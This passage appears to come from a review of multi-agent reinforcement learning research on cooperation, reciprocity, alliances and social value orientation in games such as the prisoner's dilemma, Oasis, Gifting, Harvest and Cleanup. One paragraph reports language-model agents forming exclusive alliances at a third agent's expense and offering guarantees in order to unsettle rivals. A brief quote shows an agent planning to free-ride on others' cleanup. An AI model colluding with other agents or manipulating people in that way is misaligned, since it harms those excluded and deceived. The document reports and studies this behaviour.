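| Leave it what they don't need (0.4 health a step) | 33 steps | 7 or 8 | −500 | 500 |

The average can be higher even when one agent in every row loses heavily. The gentlest of the three teams does best on average, but a selfish agent's reward gives it no incentive to be gentle.

### The referees' objections to Oasis

One referee, who saw an earlier version of these results, pointed out that all the training methods had reached a similar average reward, and asked in what sense RUSP had "solved" the dilemma. The area chair saw no difference in deaths either, and worried that asking for better results would encourage Baker to adjust the experiment until the desired outcome appeared.

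The final paper answers the first objection, since RUSP agents now earn more than selfish ones and die less often. It doesn't settle the area chair's worry, because Baker does not explain what changed between the two versions. Baker also used a different training setup from the one for the prisoner's dilemma, with batches four times as large and no past play, although past play had been crucial for stable reciprocity.

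Another referee thought the paper gave no real argument that Oasis is a social dilemma. Baker answers that selfish agents do worse than RUSP agents. This shows that selfish learning goes badly, but not that an agent gains by defecting against a cooperative partner. Baker did not compare the payoffs of different policies to test for this, as Leibo and colleagues had done for Gathering.

In a useful check, Baker trained two agents as a permanent team against the third. They consistently controlled the food and earned more than RUSP agents, so better teamwork is possible in Oasis, but RUSP agents failed to learn it. RUSP agents also learned slowly, with 1,000 training iterations taking about 3.8 million episodes. Baker calls the Oasis results preliminary, which seems right. They are good evidence that deaths became concentrated on one agent, but weaker evidence that two agents had learned to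 be loyal to each other.

### Alliances by contract

Earlier in 2020, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues had approached the same problem in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, without changing the agents' rewards. They studied games in which one player's gain is always someone else's loss. They fixed the behavior of one of three players and checked whether the other two then faced a social dilemma, which they called an alliance dilemma. Of 1,000 randomly generated games, 54% contained one.

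The main example is a game called Gifting. Each of three players has five chips and, on its turn, gives one to another player or throws one away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins 1 point, which is split if players tie for first. If everyone throws all their chips away, all three tie at zero and get a third of a point each. If two players give each other all their chips, they end with five apiece and get half a point each, while the third gets nothing. But each of the two would do better to accept the other's chips and throw its own away.

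Selfish learners stopped giving, and the game ended in a three-way tie. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one player with a program that copied the first player's moves, the first player learned to give. They concluded that reinforcement learning can adapt to reciprocity but cannot produce it on its own.

They therefore added contracts. At each step, an agent could propose a deal that named a partner, the partner's move and its own move. If two agents proposed the same deal, both had to carry it out. Two agents that could sign contracts then reliably shut out a third that couldn't. When all three could sign contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair.

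In a second version of the game, players could break a deal, but they lost 1 point if they hadn't kept it within six steps. Agents learning this version from scratch would have learned never to sign, because early on they broke most of their contracts by accident. To prevent this, the researchers made agents propose random contracts some of the time during training. The agents first signed agreements not to give and later discovered the benefits of giving. In the end, two players got half a point each and the third got nothing.

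The benefits of a team are distributed differently in each of the three games:

| Game | Without teams | Team members | Outsider | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Buddy | Everyone gets 0 | 2 a round each | Still 0 | Rises from 0 to 1.6 |
| Oasis | Deaths spread evenly | Die less often | Suffers most of the deaths | Rises |
| Gifting | 1/3 each | 1/2 each | Falls from 1/3 to 0 | Unchanged |

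In Prisoner's Buddy, the outsider loses nothing it had before. In Gifting, the allies' whole gain comes from the outsider. Oasis lies in between, because teamwork prevents some deaths and shifts many of the others onto one agent. A higher average reward is therefore good evidence of cooperation, but weak evidence that cooperation is good for everyone it affects.

Contracts require enforcement and a way to describe what each side promises. Baker argues that this is difficult when cooperation takes a long series of actions, and Hughes and colleagues agree that contracts about single moves would be too detailed for larger worlds. RUSP needs no contracts, but its designer has to control every agent's rewards during training.

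Language-model agents can form exclusive alliances. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents A, B and C competing for a limited number of low-cost hours. Any agent could offer another a guarantee. In four of six trials, A gave one to C, and it never gave one to B. In several logs, A wrote that it was "creating an ally". In others, it gave the guarantee to unsettle its rivals, because the guarantee was free. C often returned the favor and described this as strengthening the alliance. When a guarantee cost $80, the alliance was only temporary. Six trials are too few to show how common this behavior is, but the agents had an obvious use for an ally and chose one at a third agent's expense.

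### Choosing and leaving partners

Selfish learners can also learn to cooperate if they can choose whom to play with. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents see one another's past moves before choosing a partner for the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that defects earns more in the short term, but others may then avoid choosing it as a partner.

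In a more recent experiment, *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), 20 selfish agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, knowing nothing about a new partner. After every round, either partner could leave, and the game then matched both with whoever else was available. When the game instead paired agents at random every round, they soon learned to defect. With the option to leave, most learned to defect in the first round with a new partner, stay even if the partner had defected too, and then cooperate for as long as the partner did. They left partners who defected after the first round.

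The first round of mutual defection removes the advantage of moving from victim to victim. In this game, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points, mutual defection gives 1, and exploiting a cooperator gives 5. Without the first round of defection, an agent could exploit a new cooperator every round and earn 5 each time. With it, the agent gets 1 and then 5 with each partner, an average of 3 a round, which is the same as a settled pair earns. The agents took about a million episodes to reach stable cooperation.

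Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analyzed fixed rather than learned rules for leaving a partner. They proved that if agents always stay or always switch, the population ends up defecting. If pairs stay together only when both cooperate, cooperation can grow, but only if the agents differ enough in how often they cooperate. In two-round episodes, the benefit of cooperation multiplied by the variance of the agents' cooperation rates must exceed twice the cost. When everyone behaves alike, a new partner is no better or worse than the old one, so there is no reward for staying together. Variety among co-players also matters in the experiments of Weis and colleagues, and perhaps in RUSP. In the long run, the simulated populations split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors.

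Leaving a defector is a milder form of exclusion than starving a rival, and the excluded agent can end it by changing its behavior. But the freedom to choose partners can help exploiters. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents that learned both whom to choose and how to play. When agents saw only a co-player's last move, cooperation spread quickly. In the plotted runs, agents mostly chose cooperators and ignored exploiters. When agents saw the last five or ten moves, cooperation took longer to spread. An agent that retaliates has some defections on its record, so exploiters could avoid it and target agents that always cooperated.

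Adding each co-player's identity reduced cooperation more. When agents saw one past move and an identity number, they cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of interactions and concentrated their choices on a few partners. Son and colleagues attribute this to exploiters having less to learn than cooperators. An exploiter needs to learn only that one particular agent is a good victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn to resist each of its exploiters separately. When agents saw five or ten past moves along with identity, mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

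These identity numbers stayed the same throughout training, so an agent could learn a permanent habit of exploiting number 13. In Baker's three-agent reputation game, name tags changed every episode, so an agent could single out a victim only based on what it had seen that victim do.

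## What do populations with lasting differences in social preferences learn?

A RUSP agent may be generous in one episode and selfish in the next. People's attitudes toward others last longer, and McKee and colleagues trained agents whose preferences also last longer. Psychologists call a person's preference for how to divide resources between themselves and others their social value orientation (SVO).

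### From payoffs to preferences

Psychologists who work on interdependence theory distinguish the payoffs that the rules of a game set (given payoffs) from the payoffs as a player values them (effective payoffs). They argue that people act on the effective payoffs. Take Baker's prisoner's dilemma, with an altruist who cares only about the co-player's payoff and a competitor who cares only about finishing ahead:

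| Own move, co-player's move | Given payoff | Altruist's effective payoff | Competitor's effective payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2 | 4 | −6 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The altruist does better by cooperating whatever the co-player does, and the competitor does better by defecting. Social value orientation (SVO) expresses these attitudes as an angle, which is 0° for a selfish agent, 45° for a prosocial one, 90° for an altruist and negative for a competitor.

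Researchers have turned this angle into a training reward in two ways. McKee and colleagues first measure how the rewards are actually split. The observed reward angle is the angle whose tangent is the other agents' average reward divided by the agent's own. It is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. The agent then trains on

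own reward − k × |SVO − observed angle|,

where k sets the strength of the penalty. The observed angle uses rewards smoothed over recent steps, because agents rarely earn points at the same moment.

Suppose an agent with an SVO of 75° has recently earned three times as much as the others' average. Its observed angle is about 18°, which is 57° (0.99 radians) below its target. McKee and colleagues don't state whether the penalty uses radians or degrees. In radians, with k at 0.2, the agent loses 0.2 points per step, so a step in which it earns 1 point gives a training reward of 0.8. In degrees, it would lose 11 points per step. The agent avoids the penalty entirely only when the others earn, on average, 3.7 times as much as it does.

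Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a weighted sum instead, in order to create varied partners for training a selfish agent:

own reward × cos(SVO) + others' average reward × sin(SVO).

If an agent at 75° earns 3 points and the others average 1, its training reward is 3 × 0.26 + 1 × 0.97, or about 1.7. In a group of five, a point for one other agent raises the others' average by only a quarter of a point, so it adds 0.24 to this agent's reward, almost as much as a point of its own (0.26). For an agent at 45°, a point of its own adds four times as much as another agent's. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in a single round increases an agent's training reward if its angle is above about 27°, the angle at which the co-player's payoff counts half as much as its own.

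With the weighted sum, an agent whose SVO is between 0° and 90° always benefits when anyone earns more. The penalty in the other formula depends only on how the rewards are split, so agents at 45° can avoid it by all earning equally little.

### Harvest, HarvestPatch and Cleanup

McKee and colleagues used two games based on earlier work on guilt and envy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Harvest and Cleanup, in which five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. An agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

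In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more unpicked apples are nearby, and an area with no apples left stays empty. HarvestPatch is a variant that divides the apples into separate patches. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which each picked apple's chance of growing back is 0.1% per step if one apple remains in the patch, 0.5% if two remain and 2.5% if three or more do. If a patch with room for 13 apples has only one left, an agent that eats it gets 1 point and destroys the patch. If everyone leaves it alone, a second apple takes about 83 steps to appear on average and a third another 18, after which a new one grows about every four steps. The group gains from waiting, but any agent that waits risks losing the apple to another agent.

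In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if a nearby river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, and an agent has to leave the orchard to remove it. At the start there is so much waste that no apples grow. If nobody cleans, everyone gets nothing, but each agent would rather pick apples while others clean.

Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are social dilemmas by making some agents cooperate or defect and comparing their earnings. In Cleanup, they created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean.

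Researchers still use these games. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes a harder Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models on open-ended versions of two such dilemmas, and no model fully resolved either. One agent in its version of Cleanup wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

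### Higher returns and fairer shares

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew a new group of five for each episode. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four each with every agent at 0°, 45° or 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose SVOs came from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. Each mean had 16 populations. The table gives the average collective return and an equality score, which is 1 if everyone earns the same and close to 0 if one agent earns everything:

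| Population | Mean SVO | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
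| Mixed | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, the mixed populations at 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared it far more equally. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned a third more than the best mixed populations but shared the reward very unequally. An equality score of 0.29 means the reward is as unequal as if 29% of the group split it equally and the rest got nothing.

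McKee and colleagues therefore compared median returns, which a few rich agents can't raise. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 and 4.2. Both differences were statistically significant.

Most altruists earned little in HarvestPatch. The collective returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, since dividing them by 30 gives figures close to the medians in the mixed populations. If so, selfish agents averaged about 20 points each, agents at 45° about 22, and altruists 52. The selfish and 45° populations shared their rewards almost equally, so their medians must have been close to their averages. The medians of the three kinds of uniform population averaged 15.8, so the median altruist can have earned only about 5 points.

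### Why altruists split into givers and takers

If two pure altruists have one apple, each wants the other to have it, so neither eats it. Both are then worse off by their own standards than if one had eaten it. McKee and colleagues link this to an old observation from interdependence theory that in some games, if one player acts for the other's benefit, the other does better by following the payoffs the game gives it than by being equally selfless.

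A population of identical altruists can escape this problem only if some agents behave differently from the rest. In the experiments, most agents held back or cleaned, which satisfied their preferences, while a minority collected the apples and earned points from the game itself. Both groups had the same SVO, so the difference came from learning. Small early differences probably grew, because each agent that learns to hold back or clean makes collecting apples more profitable for the others.

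These roles work poorly when groups change every episode. If 9 of 30 agents are takers, a random group of five has no taker 14% of the time, and such a group eats few apples. McKee and colleagues say that these specialists keep doing the same work however much their group changes, which makes the givers naive cooperators.

Sharing rewards equally can produce the same split. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that when four agents were trained on a collective objective in Cleanup, one learned to monopolize the apples while another mostly cleaned. Some division of labor makes sense in Cleanup because walking between the river and the orchard takes time. In the 2018 experiments, groups of five agents with a "guilt" penalty for earning more than others did well when two of them did most of the cleaning. Collective return doesn't show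 whether the cleaners get a fair share of the apples.

### Generosity or diversity?

McKee and colleagues attribute the better results to diversity, but their design makes it hard to separate diversity from the level of generosity. Uniform and mixed populations have the same mean preference only at 45°. At that angle, the mixed populations earned 98 points more in HarvestPatch, which is less than half the standard deviation among the mixed populations (236). They earned 5 points more in Cleanup, where the best populations earned nearly 2,000.

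Almost all of the mixed populations' return in Cleanup comes from the populations at 60° and 75°. There were no uniform populations between 45° and 90° for comparison, so 30 identical agents at 75° might have done as well.

The mixed populations also contained hardly any selfish agents. Even with the widest spread, only about 1 in 250 agents drawn around a mean of 75° would have an SVO below 45°. The agents differed mostly in how strongly they favored others.

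McKee and colleagues tested whether mixed populations did better with a wider spread of SVO. In HarvestPatch, the median return rose slightly with spread when the mean SVO was high (p = 0.03). In Cleanup, where mixed populations had their clearest advantage, the researchers found no significant effect of this kind (p = 0.30). The test could easily have missed an effect there, because the standard deviations differed by less than 6° and none was zero.

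Later work shows how much the level of generosity can do without any diversity. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built faster versions of these games and trained agents with the same penalty formula, giving every agent the same SVO. Returns in their Cleanup were:

| SVO of every agent | Return |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 |
| 22.5° | 0.06 |
| 45° | 50.58 |
| 67.5° | 1060.25 |
| 90° | 1410.53 |

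In Guo and colleagues' version, the return rises steeply between 45° and 67.5°, roughly where it did in the mixed populations of McKee and colleagues. The two sets of returns aren't directly comparable, because the maps and learning algorithms differ. Pure altruists did best in Guo and colleagues' version, so it doesn't reproduce the result that a mean of 75° beats uniform altruism.

Another experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests why partial altruism might work better than full altruism in Cleanup, even when all agents have the same preferences. They trained agents on their own reward plus a share of everyone else's. Agents that valued a co-player's point half as much as their own earned 1,780, compared with 970 for agents that valued all points equally. With fully shared rewards, an agent gets the same training signal whether it worked or stood idle, so it struggles to learn which of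 its actions helped.

Two pieces of evidence favor the diversity explanation, though neither is conclusive. First, McKee and colleagues chose the penalty strength k (0.2 in HarvestPatch, 0.1 in Cleanup) by testing which value worked best for uniform altruists, so this tuning did not favor the mixed populations that outperformed the uniform altruists. Second, the 2021 experiments confirmed that mixed SVOs make agents behave differently from one another. The estimated probability that two agents from the same population would choose different actions in the same situation was significantly higher in mixed populations than in populations without SVO, while uniform SVO made no difference.

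But more varied behavior doesn't necessarily bring higher rewards. In the same 2021 work, larger populations also behaved more diversely, but agents from populations of eight earned no more in HarvestPatch than agents trained only with copies of themselves. That comparison varied population size, not SVOs.

### Prosocial behavior is not reciprocity

To see how agents with different SVOs behave, McKee and colleagues picked one successful mixed population for each game, both with a mean SVO of 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher SVOs were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch alone, and they kept farther away from other agents, which spread the harvesting across patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher SVOs removed more waste and went to the river with more apples still in view.

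By these measures, agents with higher SVOs were more generous on average. The measures can't show whether an agent was generous to some co-players and not to others, because an agent that always spares the last apple gets the same score as one that spares it only among agents that do the same. McKee and colleagues didn't put their agents in a group with a fixed cooperator or a fixed defector, as Baker did in the prisoner's dilemma, so the study offers no direct evidence of reciprocity.

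The earlier experiments by Hughes and colleagues came closer to reciprocity in Harvest. One agent that disliked earning less than others was enough to make a group of five sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. Its lasting difference in preferences led it to treat co-players according to their conduct, but the group lost a lot of its reward to fines. Guilt worked better in Cleanup, but only if most of the group felt it, and Hughes and colleagues describe the guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

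### RUSP in Harvest and Cleanup

Baker also trained RUSP agents on Harvest and Cleanup. Each agent sees the game as an image, so Baker added channels that show the noisy weights at the positions of the other agents. Selfish agents failed in both games, as they had in earlier work, while RUSP agents reached high collective rewards. Baker calls these rewards competitive with those of published methods but did not compare them directly, because the learning algorithms differed.

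Noise was unimportant in these two games. Agents did well if their weights changed from episode to episode, even if they could see the weights exactly. But in the three-agent Hold Out test, agents trained without noise never learned to reciprocate.

The choice of measure may explain part of this. For Harvest and Cleanup, Baker reports only the collective reward, which agents can earn by cooperating unconditionally. If noise had made agents better at resisting a greedy harvester, we would not see it when trained agents play only with each other.

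Cooperation in these games may also require less reciprocity. In the versions that Guo and colleagues analyzed, no game combined greed and fear as the prisoner's dilemma does. In Cleanup, an agent does better by defecting when enough others are cleaning, which is greed, as in chicken. In Harvest, an agent does better by defecting if some others defect, which is fear, as in a stag hunt, but by cooperating if all the others cooperate. Once a group has learned restraint in a game like Harvest, its members have a reason to continue without any threat of retaliation. They have no such reason in the prisoner's dilemma, so anything that makes agents watch each other is more valuable there.

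Prisoner's Buddy fits this explanation less well. Its two-player version is also a stag hunt, yet Baker reports that noise made teams more stable there. This may be because an agent in Prisoner's Buddy has to choose a particular partner, while an agent in Harvest or Cleanup can help the whole group without knowing who will return the favor.

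## Why does a mix of generous and selfish partners teach reciprocity in some games and not in others?

Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish agent against partners with different SVOs, a more direct test than McKee and colleagues' of whether agents treat generous and selfish co-players differently. The agent learned to adjust to its partner in two of three two-player games, but it returned cooperation for cooperation in only one. The games' payoffs explain most of this pattern.

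### A selfish agent among frozen partners

The researchers trained four agents together, with SVOs of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. Each agent played half its episodes against copies of itself and half against the others. The researchers then froze the four agents, so that they stopped learning, and trained a new "best-response" agent to earn as much reward for itself as it could against them. Finally, they tested this agent with players it had never met. For comparison, they trained another best-response agent against four frozen selfish agents. They ran the whole procedure three times.

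*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) supplied the games and the unfamiliar test players. In the two-player games, agents walk around a map and collect green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one agent hits the other with a beam, each receives a payoff that depends on the mix both are carrying. An agent with six green resources and one red plays as if it cooperated with probability 6/7. Trained agents usually interact more than 50 times in an episode.

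### The best reply in each game

These are an agent's payoffs if both players commit fully to one move:

| Own move, co-player's move | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a partner cooperates with probability x, whatever the agent does. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns 4x on average and defecting earns 2, so the agent should cooperate if x is above one half. In chicken, cooperating earns 2 + x and defecting earns 5x, so the agent should cooperate if x is below one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3x and defecting earns 1 + 4x, so defecting is always better. Repeating the game doesn't change these results, because the partner's behavior doesn't depend on the agent's.

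The best replies to unconditional partners therefore have a degree of reciprocity of 1 in the stag hunt, −1 in chicken and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent trained against varied partners learned roughly these replies:

- In the stag hunt, it tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The selfish agents had all learned to defect, so the agent trained against them always defected.
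- In chicken, it tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. Its policy was conditional, but it was the reverse of reciprocity. The agent trained against selfish partners sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, regardless of its partner.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected against everyone, as did the agent trained against selfish partners.

The evidence for the first two findings comes from plots that compare how often the agent cooperated with each test player and how often that player cooperated with the agent. Some test players copy the agent's last move, so their cooperation would match the agent's even if the agent ignored them. This could exaggerate the matching in the stag hunt, but it can't explain the result in chicken, where the agent did the opposite of its partner.

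### Scores against unfamiliar players

Madhushani and colleagues rescaled the rewards in each test so that the best agent scored 1 and the worst scored 0, then averaged over the tests for each game. An agent that acted at random scored 0 in every game. The "exploiter" trained directly on the test players, so its score shows roughly how well an agent could do.

| Game | Trained against varied SVOs | Trained against selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent | Exploiter |
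|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

Training against the final versions of the varied partners beat ordinary selfish training only in the stag hunt, and by a small margin. With three training runs and no reported error ranges, gaps this small could be due to chance.

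The test players help to explain the pattern. In six of the ten two-player tests, the partner responds to what the agent does. Agapiou and colleagues describe the best way to play against each:

| Test player | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Always defects | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
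| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Alternate | Cooperate |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Punish, then cooperate | Punish, then alternate | Punish, then cooperate |

In the stag hunt, an agent that matches its partner does well in every row. If the partner starts by defecting, the agent defects too, and this punishment makes the partner switch to tit-for-tat.

In chicken, doing the opposite of the partner works only in the first two rows. Against grim trigger, the agent earns 5 once by defecting against an apparent cooperator, but can then earn at most 2 per interaction instead of 3. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always does the opposite of its partner's last move earns 0, 2, 3 and 5 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2.5. Taking turns at defecting would earn an average of 3.5. (This version of chicken therefore fails Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma,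 which requires steady cooperation to earn more than taking turns.) Against a player that defects until punished, the agent keeps giving way and never punishes it.

Madhushani and colleagues explain the scores in chicken differently. They note that most test players defect often, and that the agents trained against selfish partners responded better to players that cooperated about 40% of the time. The two explanations are compatible, because exploiting a grim-trigger player turns it into a defector.

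By their payoffs for the stag hunt, cooperating with a defector earns 0 and defecting against one earns 2, though they write that the two earn the same. The agent trained against varied partners occasionally cooperated with players that always defected, which probably reduced its lead.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both best-response agents always defected, yet the one trained against selfish partners scored higher. The researchers found this surprising and did not explain it. They counted an interaction as defection whenever red resources outnumbered green ones, so the two agents may still have carried different mixes or interacted at different speeds.

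### Five players and four kinds of mushroom

In Externality Mushrooms, five players eat mushrooms that benefit different people. A red one gives its eater 1 point. A green one rewards everyone, including the eater, and a blue one rewards everyone except the eater. An orange one takes 0.1 points from the eater and has a 25% chance of destroying each red mushroom.

Eating a red mushroom releases three spores, each with a 25% chance of growing into a new red one, so it leaves 0.75 replacements on average. If everyone eats only red mushrooms, each initial red mushroom provides about 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4 meals before the supply runs out. Eating a green mushroom leaves an average of 0.75 red ones and 1.2 green ones. So someone has to eat the green or blue mushrooms to keep the supply going, but each player would rather leave that to the others, as in the game of chicken.

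The researchers added a fifth partner with an SVO of 90°. Partners with high SVOs ate more green and blue mushrooms, while partners with low SVOs ate red and even orange mushrooms. But the best-response agent trained against them did about as well as the one trained against selfish partners (0.619 versus 0.612).

Adding earlier versions of the partners to the training set, a method called fictitious co-play, helped much more, raising the scores to 0.764 with varied partners and 0.846 with selfish ones. Madhushani and colleagues conclude that agents benefit from meeting less skilled partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, earlier versions lowered the score with varied partners to 0.702 and barely changed it with selfish ones (0.783). Earlier versions of an unconditional player probably respond no more to their co-players than the final version does.

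### What the partners in the prisoner's dilemma lacked

The partners' own preferences explain why they became unconditional. The table shows when a partner does best to cooperate in a single interaction, given how often its co-player cooperates:

| Partner's SVO | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | Above 68% | Below 23% | Never |
| 0° | Above 50% | Below 50% | Never |
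| 60° | Above 18% | Below 98% | Always |
| 75° | Above 11% | Always | Always |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of the four partners has one best move whatever its co-player does. The best move would depend on the co-player only for an SVO between about 14° and 34°, and none of the partners had an SVO in this range. An agent in that range would cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. Just below 34°, though, it loses very little by cooperating with a cooperator, so even a slight response from its co-player could make cooperation worthwhile.

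To see what the best-response agent was missing, suppose it plays 50 interactions of the prisoner's dilemma with each of three partners:

| Agent's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 250 | 50 | 54 |
| Always cooperate | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 49 | 150 |

The frozen partners resembled those in the first two columns, against whom constant defection earns the most, whatever the proportion of generous and selfish partners. The agent has a reason to cooperate only if some partners respond to what it does, as in the last column.

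If the other partners all defect, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection once tit-for-tat players make up more than 1 in 97 partners. A small chance of meeting tit-for-tat was enough in the argument of Kreps and colleagues for much the same reason. Unconditional cooperators favor defection, because constant defection earns 100 points more than tit-for-tat against each of them, while tit-for-tat earns 96 points more against each tit-for-tat player. Tit-for-tat players therefore have to be slightly more common than unconditional cooperators for tit-for-tat to earn more overall, so adding generous partners can make reciprocity harder to learn.

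An agent that meets only tit-for-tat players doesn't learn to reciprocate either, because always cooperating earns just as much. It also needs partners that defect whatever it does, as in the equal mix of tit-for-tat and always-defect players that Baker used to motivate RUSP.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, had already found that selfish learners exploited fixed partners that cooperated unconditionally, but that both sides did better when the partner reciprocated. The reciprocating partner combined a cooperative policy with a selfish one. It estimated how much its co-player had gained by deviating from cooperation, and once the total passed a threshold, it defected for long enough to cancel the gain.

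### How RUSP can produce responsive partners

A frozen tit-for-tat player would teach an agent to cooperate, so freezing partners is not the problem in itself. But in the experiment by Madhushani and colleagues, the partners had not learned to respond before they were frozen, and the new agent could not change them. Each partner had also kept the same SVO throughout its training, so it could not learn about its own motives by watching others.

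In RUSP, the agents are one another's partners and keep learning, and Baker redraws their weights every episode. Agents that are unsure of their weights can act as the responsive partners that give selfish agents a reason to cooperate, while selfish agents and older versions of the policy act as defectors. Some episodes also give agents weights that make cooperation worthwhile even when their partners respond only weakly, which none of the four fixed SVOs did.

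Agents that learn together don't always learn to reciprocate. Ordinary selfish learners end up defecting, as did Baker's agents when they all had identical noise. One way to test the explanation would be to freeze a set of RUSP agents and train a selfish agent against them. If the RUSP agents reciprocate strongly enough, the selfish agent should learn to cooperate. Baker reports no such test.

### Hiding who the partner is

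Weis and colleagues ran a test without social preferences. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 1 point and gives the co-player 2, so cooperation again becomes worthwhile in the long run at a degree of reciprocity of one half. In half of all episodes, their selfish learners played with fixed players. Each fixed player had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

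Some of these random players are responsive, unlike the frozen SVO agents. To simplify, suppose each responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability p if the agent cooperated and q if it defected. Then p − q averages zero but is above one half for one player in eight. An agent that treated all of them alike would do best to defect, but one that could recognize the responsive eighth would earn more by cooperating with them. The learners were not told whom they faced, so they had to find out by playing. They ended up cooperating with each other, with both a standard learning method and a new one that predicts how the game will continue.

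In the ablation that brought back defection, the researchers gave each agent a description of its co-player before the game. For a fixed player, the description listed its probability of cooperating in each situation, and for another learner it was all zeros.

The mixture of partners was the same as before, so variety alone is not enough to teach reciprocity. An agent given the fixed player's strategy can choose the best reply without observing what that player does. The row of zeros identifies the co-player as another learner, and what the agent has learned about responding to fixed players need not carry over. The two learners are then much like ordinary selfish agents in self-play. Without the description, a learner has to treat every co-player as one that might respond, and adapts to what the co-player does. That gives the other learner a reason to cooperate. Weis and colleagues trace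 the cooperation to each learner's attempts to extort the other. However, some pairs trained with the standard method from such a starting point later fell back into defection.

The ablation both reveals the fixed players' strategies and identifies the learners. Given the reasoning above, identifying the learners probably matters more, because it distinguishes games between learners from all other games. An experiment could test this by identifying the learners while keeping the fixed players' strategies hidden.

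## Do the agents infer who cares about them, or follow a simpler rule?

A RUSP agent defects more against a co-player that always defects than against one that always cooperates. It may be estimating how much each co-player values the agent's reward, or it may have learned something like tit-for-tat, which responds only to the co-player's moves. The two kinds of agent behave alike in simple cases, but they should differ when, for example, a co-player defects by accident or helps only because helping doesn't reduce its own reward.

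### What the published tests can separate

The two-player test with fixed co-players doesn't show whether the agents infer who cares about them or follow a simpler rule such as tit-for-tat. An agent could play tit-for-tat there without memory, because its network receives both players' last moves as inputs. Baker takes the agents' recurrent networks as a sign that they track reputations in memory, but reports no attempt to find out what the memory contains. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have reported decoding an estimate of a co-player's motives from the memory of agents trained in social dilemmas.

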